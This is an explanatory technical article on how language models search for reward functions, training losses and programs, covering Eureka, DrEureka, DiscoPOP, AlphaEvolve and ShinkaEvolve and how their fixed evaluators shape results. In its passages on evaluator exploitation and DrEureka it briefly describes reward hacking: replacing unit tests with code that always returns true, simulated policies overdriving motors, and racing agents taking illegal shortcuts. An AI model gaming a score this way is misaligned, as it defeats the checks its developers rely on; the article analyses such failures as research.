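# Automated evaluators in language-model searches for rewards, losses and algorithms

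## How a language model searches for an objective, and what stays fixed

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting it to raise or lower a number. In reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by trial and error, the number is a reward, which a reward function computes from what the agent does. In most other training, the number is a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Reward functions and losses are both objectives. People usually write them by hand, mostly by guesswork. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal.

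Since 2023, several groups have used language models to write rewards, losses and algorithms. Eureka, from NVIDIA and three American universities, searches for reward functions that teach simulated robots. A search known as DiscoPOP, after the loss it found, comes from Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge and looks for losses that train chat models. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, search for programs of many kinds. In all four, a language model writes candidates, an automatic procedure scores them, and high-scoring candidates influence the next ones. People choose the scoring procedure before the search begins.

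### The loop

The language model that writes is the proposer. Each reward function, loss or program that it writes is a candidate, and the evaluator is whatever procedure gives a candidate its score without a human grading it. A round of the search goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a prompt that describes the task and the code a candidate has to fit into. It writes one or more candidates, as code.
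2. Quick checks throw out candidates that crash or return output of the wrong shape.
3. If the candidate is an objective, a model now trains on it. This is inner training. A candidate that is an ordinary program simply runs.
4. The evaluator scores the trained model, or the program's output.
5. Good candidates go back into the prompt with their scores, and the proposer tries again.

The outer search is the whole loop, with inner training as one step inside it.

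Eureka's proposer, GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions per round. Each one trains a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, in a simulator. The best of the 16 goes into the next prompt. Each run lasts five rounds, and five independent runs per task produce 400 candidates. A score alone doesn't show which part of a reward function helped, so Ma and colleagues also give GPT-4 a text summary of how each component of the reward changed during training.

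The search that produced DiscoPOP starts from published losses and their scores, and goes through about 100 candidates. Earlier automated searches tuned the parameters of a template or combined pieces of a small purpose-built language. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) stress in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* that a language model needs no such template because it can write the losses in Python.

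### The reward design problem

The formal version is older than language models. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what would make one reward function better than another, and answered with a second function that sits above it, the fitness function. Eureka adapts their definition. A reward design problem has four parts:

- a world model M: the states the environment can be in, the actions available, and the rule by which actions change states;
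- a space of possible reward functions R;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes a reward function and returns the policy that training on it produces, A(R);
- a fitness function F, which takes a policy and returns a single number.

The task is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)), where F represents the evaluator. The definition lets the search use F only by submitting a policy and getting a number back.

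R is used because F is often too sparse to train on directly. On 20 of Eureka's 29 tasks, F is a yes-or-no test of success, so an agent that never succeeds by accident gets no information about what to change. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for intermediate progress to guide training toward the real goal.

Singh and colleagues used a small grid world to show how much a good reward can differ from the fitness function it is meant to serve. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by one for each time step in which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but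 not thirsty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards penalised thirst so heavily that the agent was seldom thirsty but had lower fitness.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward in the space can never do worse than F used directly, because F can itself be turned into a reward and that reward is in the space. This guarantee applies only to the true optimum, which a search that stops after 400 candidates may well miss.

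DiscoPOP's problem has the same shape. Its training data are pairs of answers to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair one computes ρ, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with a frozen reference copy of itself. The loss is f(βρ), where β is a constant that sets the scale. A standard method, direct preference optimization, uses f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). The search looks for a different f, and Lu and colleagues write its goal as

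maximise E[ η(π_K) | train(f) ]

Here π_K is the model after K steps of training on f, η measures downstream performance, and E averages over the randomness of training. So f takes the place of R, training that of A, and η that of F. Eureka measures F in a simulator, whereas DiscoPOP's η is the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the trained model's answers.

### Two things called the goal

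"The objective" could therefore mean either the discovered objective (R or f), which inner training optimises, or the criterion (F or η) that the outer search used to select it.

Suppose a simulated robot hand has to stand a fallen cup upright. F is the share of 100 test episodes that end with the cup standing. Each episode lasts 300 steps. The proposer writes three reward functions, and each is used to train a policy from scratch.

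| Candidate | What it pays for | What the trained policy does | Reward per episode | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 point if the cup stands at the end | Flails; almost never succeeds, so learns almost nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| R2 | Up to 1 point per step for fingertips near the cup | Rests its fingers on the cup and stays there | 290 | 0.01 |
| R3 | Up to 1 point per step, half for nearness and half for how vertical the cup is | Grips the cup and swings it upright | 240 | 0.82 |

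The search keeps R3 because its policy scores highest on F. R2's policy collected more reward, but each candidate has its own reward scale, so only F can be used to compare them. R1 rewards exactly what F measures, yet its policy scores much lower on F than the policy trained with R3, which rewards nearness, something F doesn't measure.

Suppose the policy trained on R3 bangs the cup down hard enough to crack a real one. F stays at 0.82 because it measures only whether the cup stands. If a fourth candidate produced a gentle policy that succeeded in 80 episodes out of 100, it would score 0.80 and rank below R3, even if the proposer had explained in a comment why gentleness is a good idea.

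### Objectives and programs

Eureka and DiscoPOP search for objectives, so each candidate requires a training run, whereas many of the programs that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for need no training. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied FunSearch to several problems, including finding the largest possible set of vectors that obeys a certain rule. Each candidate is a short function that ranks vectors. Fixed code builds a set from the ranking, and the evaluator checks that the set obeys the rule and returns its size.

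When the program being searched for is a loss or a learning rule, program search becomes objective search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) allows for this because its evaluation function may train a machine-learning model and test it. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite algorithms that learn to play games against opponents, and scores each algorithm by how little an ideal opponent could exploit the resulting strategy. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over the update rule, the code that turns experience into changes in the agent.

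*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which describes an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, includes a real case that works like the cup example. Some language models split their layers into "experts" and route each token, a small chunk of text, to a few of them. Without correction, the router tends to overuse a handful of experts, so developers add a loss that spreads the load. Lange and colleagues searched for a better one. Their fitness function, which the search tried to minimize, was the sum of the model's final prediction error and the distance of the load from a perfectly even split. The winning loss kept an established formula and added a penalty for any expert whose share of tokens drops below a small floor. A multiplier increases the penalty when the router concentrates on few experts. Neither the floor nor the multiplier is in the fitness function. The proposer added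 both, and the search kept them because they lowered the sum that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

### What "fixed" covers

The prompt changes every round in these searches. AlphaEvolve can have the language model rewrite its own instructions, and ShinkaEvolve sends more of its requests to whichever of several language models has recently produced improvements. The scoring rule, the test cases and the interface normally stay fixed.

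The scoring rule turns behaviour into a number, such as the share of cups left standing, the size of a valid set, or a grade out of ten. Even with a fixed rule, the number can vary between runs because training has random elements. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) therefore train three agents per candidate and average their success.

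Test cases are the situations in which the rule applies. FunSearch scores a program on inputs the user specifies, such as the dimension of the vectors or a collection of packing problems. AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first and drop a candidate that fails them, so two candidates may be run on different tests, but the user writes all the stages in advance.

The interface specifies what a candidate may read and what it must return. A DiscoPOP candidate reads four numbers, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers under both the model and its reference copy, and returns one number, so it can't use the text of the answers. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the blocks of code that can change, and the rest stays as written. An interface can be loosened without changing the scoring rule. Jaswal and colleagues note that earlier reward searches, including Eureka, take the agent's observations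 as given. They let the proposer write the observations as well as the reward, but kept the success metric fixed. Searching over rewards alone and searching over observations alone each failed on at least one of their five tasks.

Eureka also fixes the learning algorithm, including settings that engineers had tuned for the human-written rewards. Each score therefore reflects both the reward function and one particular way of training on it, so a reward function that would have done well under other settings can get a low score.

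### Coded evaluators and judges

All the evaluators described so far, except DiscoPOP's, are coded evaluators, which are ordinary program code, such as a simulator measurement or a mathematical check. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, as GPT-4 is in DiscoPOP. AlphaEvolve offers a language-model judge as an option for qualities that are hard to specify in code, such as a program's simplicity (Novikov et al.).

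Either kind can become unreliable when it is optimized. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Reward Function Design* mentions a coding reward that increases with each unit test passed, so replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true" can earn a high score. Evaluator exploitation occurs when a candidate scores well through a flaw like this instead of by doing what the evaluator's author wanted. It can happen in two places in a search for objectives, because inner training optimizes R while the outer search optimizes F.

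The usual safeguard is a held-out evaluation, a test that played no part in the search. When Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve on programming contests, they used the public test score as the fitness function, then submitted the best program to the private tests and reported that result. A held-out test catches a candidate that fits the search's test cases too closely. It is much less useful if it misses the same flaws as the evaluator, as a second batch of 100 cup episodes would miss the cracked cup.

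Several of the people who build these systems say that the need for an evaluator limits what the systems can do. Novikov and colleagues write that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside their scope because they need an automated metric. Lange and colleagues list as a limitation that a human expert has to supply the objective function and the evaluation. Cardenoso (2025) similarly writes that automated reward design still relies on metrics that people engineer first, and that this is most limiting in new or ill-defined environments where nobody has a metric.

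Language-model judges seem to avoid this limit, since they need only a written instruction, while a coded evaluator needs a formula. But what can a search select when its evaluator never changes? And does using a judge expand that set, or does the same limit remain in the judge's prompt and weights, where it is harder to see?

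## Eureka: reward code scored by a task metric

The evaluator in Eureka, the task metric F, is usually a single line of code. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, F is how long the pole stays up. For a quadcopter that should hover at a point, F is minus its distance from that point. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer has moved more than 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, F is the distance it gains from one step to the next. These metrics existed before anyone ran a search, because they came with the two public benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used: nine tasks from NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator and the twenty two-handed manipulation tasks of Dexterity.

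### One round of the search

GPT-4's prompt contains the task in English, general tips on writing rewards, and part of the simulator's source code, but not the formula for F. A script cuts the code down to the lines that compute the agent's observations. Those lines show which variables exist, such as fingertip positions or how far the drawer is open, and leave out any existing reward. The tips are the same for every task. They include passing reward terms through an exponential and having the program return each component separately as well as the total.

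GPT-4 then writes its 16 programs independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment. Inner training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each candidate gets only one PPO run at this stage, so a mediocre reward can rank first by luck. The next prompt keeps only the best program and the summary of its training, and drops older programs.

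Ma and colleagues call the summary "reward reflection". It lists the values of the reward components and of F at regular intervals during training. The prompt also includes instructions for using it: rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, rescale or drop a component that hardly changes, and rescale one that is much larger than the others.

In one published Eureka example, a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation, and F counts consecutive successes. The reward from the first round had a single term, for closeness to the target, and scored 9.29. GPT-4 rated that term mostly adequate and added a penalty, which it described as being for large angular velocities. The new reward scored 10.43.

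The code doesn't match that description. The penalty is zero for an angular speed ω below 5 and exp(−10(ω − 5)) above 5. It is therefore close to 1 just above the threshold and shrinks as the speed increases, to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.00005 at 6. An object that spins very fast incurs almost no penalty. The mistake had no effect on selection, which used only F, and F went up. Each candidate had only one training run, so some of the gain may also be luck.

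### Every place F enters

F does more in Eureka than rank the 16 candidates of a round:

- **Selection within a round.** The candidate with the highest F goes into the next prompt.
- **Selection across rounds and runs.** The search keeps the highest-scoring reward so far, and Ma and colleagues generally report the best of the five independent runs.
- **Feedback.** The values of F during training are part of the text that GPT-4 receives.
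- **Choice of checkpoint.** In the published examples, a candidate's score is the highest F its policy reached at any point in training. For final rewards, the researchers took the best of 10 saved checkpoints in each training run.
- **The reported result.** The comparison with human rewards is a comparison of F.

The researchers test each final reward in five new PPO runs and average the results. This reveals when a reward was selected because of a lucky run, but it can't reveal a flaw in F, because F also scores the new runs.

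The search also optimises F rather than the English description if the two differ, and they seem to differ in at least one of the door tasks. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenOutward as closing an open one. The appendix lists the same F for both, equal to 1 when a distance called door_handle_dist is below 0.5, so F can fit at most one of the two descriptions. This may only be a mistake in the documentation.

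### What shaping adds, and how Ma and colleagues measure it

One baseline, called Sparse, uses F as the reward. In the kettle task, where two hands have to pour water into a bucket, F is 1 only if the spout comes within 0.05 of the bucket. An untrained policy almost never gets the spout that close, so Sparse gives it almost nothing to learn from. The human-written reward gives partial credit for fingers near the two handles. Once both hands are close, it adds credit for bringing the spout towards the bucket.

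For the Isaac tasks, whose metrics have different units, Ma and colleagues report a human-normalised score:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the F that a policy reaches after training on the named reward. A score of 0 means the new reward did no better than training on F directly, and a score of 1 means it matched the human reward, provided the human reward beats Sparse. If Sparse reaches 0.1, the human reward 0.5 and Eureka's reward 0.7, the score is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. On the Dexterity tasks, F is a success test, so the researchers plot success rates instead.

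### The 2023 results

Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%) overall. The abstract says Eureka "outperforms" human experts on 83% of tasks, so that figure appears to count ties.

The abstract also gives an average normalised improvement of 52%. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, because a few were very large (one cabinet reward reached 11.98). The limit stops one task from dominating the average, and it also makes a reward much worse than Sparse count as zero instead of a negative number.

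The comparison is biased in both directions. The PPO settings were tuned for the human rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka's reward is the best of about 400 candidates, selected with the same F that measures the result, and is compared with only one human reward per task.

An earlier system called Language to Rewards (L2R) had a language model fill in a template and call ready-made reward functions. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as pole balancing but much worse on robots with many joints, even though Ma and colleagues built its components from the human-written rewards where they could. They attribute the difference to Eureka's freedom to write ordinary code.

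They also removed or changed parts of Eureka to see what mattered:

- Without reward reflection, GPT-4 saw only the values of F, and the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger on complex robots.
- Drawing 32 candidates in a single round gave worse rewards than two rounds of 16, on both benchmarks.
- With GPT-3.5 as the proposer, results got worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks.
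- On the Dexterity tasks they selected for this test, starting from the human reward beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka. On the kettle task the human reward succeeded 11% of the time, and one step of revision took this to 91%.

The kettle result fits Ma and colleagues' hypothesis that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. F stayed the same in all four tests.

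### How new the rewards are

Ma and colleagues call Eureka's rewards novel. They tested this because many of the Isaac tasks are widely used in research, so GPT-4 might have produced known rewards with cosmetic changes. They computed the Eureka reward and the human reward at every step of a training run and correlated the two. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward that scored 11.98.

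That cabinet reward has three terms. Two measure how near the gripper and the fingers are to the handle, and neither can exceed 1. The third is exp(20 × drawer opening), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 when it is open by 0.39. Almost all the available reward therefore comes from opening the drawer, which is the quantity F tests. The code is new, and a human engineer might well not have written it, but its goal was already defined in the benchmark's F. Correlation is a crude measure here anyway, because two rewards can have the same best outcome and still rise and fall differently on the way there.

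Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise version of the test in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. Their system writes rewards for a car-racing game as weighted sums of components. Before correlating a generated reward with a reference reward, they adjusted its weights to match the reference as closely as possible, so that only differences in the components would remain. The generated rewards still looked fairly different from the reward that experts had designed for GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. But their average correlation with one of the language model's own best rewards was nearly 1.0, so the model had mostly been writing the same components with different weights.

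Pen spinning is Eureka's best-known result, and Ma and colleagues describe it as the first rapid pen spinning by a simulated five-fingered hand. They first trained a policy to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had found for that task. They then continued training it with the same reward on a fixed sequence of target poses that make up one spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many consecutive cycles. A policy trained only on random orientations couldn't finish one cycle, and neither could a policy trained only on the sequence. Eureka supplied the reward, but the researchers chose the spin, broke it into poses, decided the order of training and defined what counted as reaching a pose.

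### Human text in place of F

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want and may not exist. Their example is running "in a stable gait", which is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. They therefore tried a version without F on the humanoid. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward, and a person watched the trained agent and wrote comments that replaced the automatic summary.

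The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump. After a comment asking for running, the agent moved its legs alternately but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The next reward made it hop on one foot. In its fourth attempt, GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier, and the person asked for the penalty to be restored.

Twenty students not involved in the research then compared two videos, shown in random order, one of this agent and one of the agent trained with the best reward that ordinary Eureka had found. A large majority preferred the agent shaped by comments, although it ran a bit slower.

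F for this task measures forward progress, so it ranks the two agents in the opposite order. This is direct evidence, though only from one task and one pair of agents, that the reward with the highest F may not be the one people judge best. The procedure also removes most of Eureka's search, because each round produces only one candidate and leaves nothing to select from. It also requires a person to watch every agent.

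### DrEureka on a real robot

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to physical robots and found another gap between F and what they wanted. In simulation, a policy can often raise its score by driving the motors too hard or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. They kept F but changed the prompt to ask GPT-4 for stability and smoothness terms.

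The system also automates domain randomization, which varies physical quantities such as friction and mass during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact simulation. It first changes one quantity at a time and records the range over which an initial policy still succeeds. GPT-4 then chooses which quantities to vary, and by how much, within those ranges. It generates 16 such configurations, and separate policies are trained with each.

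The main test had a four-legged robot walk along a 5-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second:

| Training setup | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best version | 1.83 | 5.00 |

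Plain Eureka had neither the safety instruction nor randomization. Adding the instruction alone took the robot from standing still to 1.21 metres per second, so the reward explains much of the failure. Each figure seems to rest on a single discovered reward, so another search might give a different gap. The track is a fully held-out evaluation, since real-world speed played no part in the search for the reward. It revealed a problem that would not have shown up in more simulated episodes scored by F.

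The safety instruction changes what GPT-4 writes but not how the search ranks it, so the search would keep a candidate that left out the safety terms if it scored higher in simulation. Ma and colleagues also had no fair way to rank the 16 versions in simulation, because each trains under its own simulated physics. They tested all 16 on the robot, and they list the lack of a selection method as a limitation.

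The most unusual task was getting the robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball, for which no ready-made reward or randomization settings existed. The robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for more than four minutes outdoors, although the simulator can't properly model a soft ball.

### What later systems use instead

Many later systems still depend on a metric. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues group Auto MC-Reward, which writes rewards for Minecraft, with Eureka because both assume a metric or success signal. They put Text2Reward and Revolve in another group, where the search relies on human feedback about the trained agents. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation. It includes the metrics in the task specification and gives the proposer raw metric values instead of rankings, so that a revision can target one weakness. *R²E* (2026) changes how rewards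 are proposed, dividing reward design among specialised roles and moving from broad exploration to refinement.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), language models write F instead of a person. The system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the robot and the task. One model proposes a metric, and another writes Python code to compute it and rank candidates by it. The system does this three times in the first round, and the three resulting programs stay fixed for the rest of the search. At the end of each round, each program picks a best candidate, and a majority vote decides between them.

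Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, running each system ten times per task. Judged by the best of the ten runs, LEARN-Opt beat the simulator's default reward on three tasks. It did far better than Eureka on the cabinet task, and on most of the others the difference between the two systems was within the margin of error. Averaged over all ten runs, both systems did worse than the default reward on every task.

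So a lot depends on finding the good run, which Cardenoso and Caarls identified with metrics they had written themselves. A user without such a metric would need another way to find it. The averages also make Eureka look weaker than the 2023 results did, though the setups differ a good deal. The rerun used a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-nano), 8 candidates per round instead of 16, and a different learning algorithm.

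Ma, Subramanian and colleagues went further and dropped F from the search. They argue that a metric can be as hard to write as the reward. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and sportsmanship has no obvious formula. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, a filter keeps five, and five agents train. GPT-4.1 compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a statistical model turns its preferences into a ranking. A person watches only the winner and writes a comment for the next round. (Other systems skip the reward code and learn a reward from a model's preferences.)

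GPT-4.1's choices matched those of human judges on 74% of pairs, while the humans agreed with each other on 79%. The filter, which scores a new reward by its agreement with earlier preferences, worked less well. It needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing, but one search collects at most 40.

All ten searches with human comments produced agents that stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track, and three of those agents finished ahead of GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments, only three of the ten searches produced agents that stayed within the limits, and one agent beat GT Sophy. The pairwise judge was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the comments of a person who watched one agent per round.

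The researchers chose the metrics for these limits by hand and took the thresholds from GT Sophy's driving. They included time off the track after seeing some agents gain places by taking illegal shortcuts. They used the limits as a rough formula for sportsmanship only in the final comparison.

They also tried racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, two tasks that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in this game. A single search for each task produced the behaviour they wanted. People judged the results by watching, and the researchers make no claim about how close either agent came to the best possible driving.

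## DiscoPOP: training losses scored by a language-model judge

DiscoPOP, which Lu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, was a search for better ways to train chat models. Nobody has a formula for a good chat answer, so the search couldn't rank its candidates with simulator code and used GPT-4 as a judge instead.

### From ranked answers to a loss

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to prefer some answers over others. For the last stage they use pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the chat model to maximise

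E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here r is the predicted reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref. A larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

Offline preference optimization drops the reward model and the trial and error, and trains directly on the stored pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets there with some algebra:

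1. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form. It gives an answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).
2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
3. For two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels. The reward of the preferred answer y_w exceeds that of the rejected answer y_l by βρ, where ρ = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).
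4. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, assumes that a rater prefers y_w with probability σ(βρ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, which equals log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

Suppose the reference copy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. After some training they are −118 and −115. Then ρ is 2 − (−5) = 7. If β is 0.05, βρ is 0.35 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.533. Most of the change came from making the rejected answer less likely. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for an open-source training tool, describes this as typical of DPO.

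The logistic curve in step 4 depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and researchers have tried other curves. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βρ), which is zero once βρ reaches 1. IPO uses (βρ − 1)², which also penalizes values above 1. As Sakana AI notes, such methods often differ by only a few lines of code, so a language model can write a new one in a single reply.

### How the search ran

GPT-4's instructions include the DPO code as an example of the required format, give β as 0.05, and encourage it to draw on known classification losses. The first message lists four published losses with their scores. GPT-4 replies with a short rationale, a name and a Python function. If the function fails the unit tests, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.

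A valid loss then replaces DPO in the last stage of an existing training recipe. The starting model is a version of Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma already trained with supervised fine-tuning. It trains on about 7,000 preference pairs for two passes, which takes half an hour on eight GPUs. The learning rate and other settings stay as they were for DPO, much as Eureka kept the settings tuned for human rewards.

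The trained model then answers MT-Bench's 80 questions. GPT-4 grades the answers from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the candidate's fitness. GPT-4 also proposes the losses, but as proposer it receives only the average grade from this evaluation, which its instructions describe as performance on "a downstream task". It isn't given the questions, the answers or the grading instructions, so it has no direct way to tailor a loss to the judge.

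Lu and colleagues published the log of one run. Of its 18 proposals, 14 passed the unit tests and were used in training, and only one of those beat DPO's score of 7.888.

GPT-4's comments in the log are often wrong about the scores. It wrote that its first loss had outperformed the hinge and squared losses, although that loss had scored below both. Later it tried label smoothing, a technique that discourages overconfident predictions, but coded it incorrectly. The code averaged one term with a target of 0.9 and another with a target of 0, which is the same as a target of 0.45, so the loss was lowest when the model slightly favoured the rejected answer. This loss scored 6.425, the lowest in the log. GPT-4 then wrote that label smoothing may not suit the task, and the search dropped the idea without testing a correct version.

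Bad reasoning also led to the run's one success. GPT-4 proposed giving less weight to "older" pairs, but implemented this using their position within a batch, which is unrelated to their age. That loss scored 7.872, just below DPO. GPT-4 described this as a slight increase and built on it with a loss that gives less weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. The new loss, PADLL, scored 7.941 and later did well on other tests too. As with Eureka's mislabelled penalty, the search selected only on the score.

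### The loss named DiscoPOP

GPT-4 called the winning formula the "log ratio modulated loss", and the researchers renamed it DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic loss from DPO with an exponential loss:

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · e^(−βρ), with τ = 0.05

(The paper first prints the formula with a sign error. This corrected line matches GPT-4's code.) During the search β was also 0.05, so the blending weight was simply σ(ρ). When ρ is well below zero, the loss is almost exactly DPO's. When ρ is well above zero, it is almost exactly the exponential. Near zero it has to cross from one curve to the other, and the exponential is higher there (1 against 0.693). The crossing produces a hump:

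| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss | Direction in which DiscoPOP pushes ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 | up |
| −5 | 0.826 | 0.829 | up |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 | none (bottom of a dip) |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 | down |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 | none (top of the hump) |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 | up |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 | up |

The slope at zero matters most, because every pair starts there: at the beginning of training the model and its reference copy are identical, so ρ = 0. Write z for βρ. The blending weight is then 0.5, and it rises at a rate of 1/(4τ) = 5. The slope of the loss in z is

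5 × (1 − 0.693) + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1) ≈ +0.78

DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. Training moves against the slope, so DPO's first step raises ρ and makes the preferred answers relatively more likely. DiscoPOP's first step lowers ρ, moving the model towards the answers that raters rejected. Every pair has the same slope at the start of training, so DiscoPOP's first gradient is DPO's gradient reversed and multiplied by about 1.57.

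Lu and colleagues describe this as "negative gradients at the starting point", which seems to contradict the positive slope. But a negative slope would hardly be surprising, since DPO has one too, so they may mean the direction in which training pushes ρ, which is negative. The positive slope is supported by their appendix, which gives a local minimum at −2.37 and a local maximum at 1.44, so the loss must rise between them. The appendix labels these positions as values of βρ, but the loss values printed beside them fit only if the positions are values of ρ with β at 0.05.

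How the model recovers from this start is less clear. An update on one pair also shifts ρ for others, and a change of 1.44 in total log-probability is small for an answer hundreds of tokens long. Some pairs therefore presumably end up beyond 1.44, where the loss pushes ρ in the right direction. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may act as a curriculum or add useful randomness.

The DiscoPOP paper also suggests that the dip may catch noisy or mislabelled pairs. In a data set of film reviews, 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the dip and the hump. The two answers in those pairs were unusually close in quality, with an average gap of 0.98 on the scale of a sentiment classifier, against 3.9 for all other pairs. But the printed breakdown of those other pairs is inconsistent, because the averages work only if the largest group, 92% of the data, has the largest gap. That group probably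 lies above the hump, and pairs below the dip probably have an average gap of 1.14, nearly as small as that of the pairs in between. In that case the model may simply do badly on close pairs, as it would with any loss.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyzes DPO, SLiC, IPO and several other losses, assuming that the loss decreases near the starting point. DiscoPOP doesn't meet that condition, and human theorists would have been unlikely to propose a loss that starts in the wrong direction.

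The judge does not measure the slope or how well the trained model separates the pairs. Lu and colleagues plotted training statistics for four losses. On evaluation data, the DiscoPOP model was the least accurate of the four at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, but it scored above DPO on MT-Bench. A search that used ranking accuracy as its fitness function would have placed DiscoPOP last of the four.

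### Search scores and other tests

After the search, the researchers tested seven of the discovered losses on other tasks to check, as Sakana AI put it, that they hadn't overfitted to MT-Bench. In the first test, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to a single question with GPT-4's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. A second score adjusts for length, because such judges tend to favour longer answers. In the summarisation test, the models trained on about 8,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones that people had preferred.

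| Loss | What it does | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win % | Same, length-adjusted | Summaries win % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| DPO, official model | Logistic | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – |
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed by the spread of ρ in the batch | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |
| AQL | Logistic and hinge, with more hinge as ρ rises | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 81.87 |
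| PADLL | Logistic, halved for wrongly ranked pairs | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by distance from a moving threshold | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.03 |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 86.33 |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, mixed by ρ | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |
| PFL | Small logistic loss for correctly ranked pairs, large hinge loss for the rest | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 79.84 |

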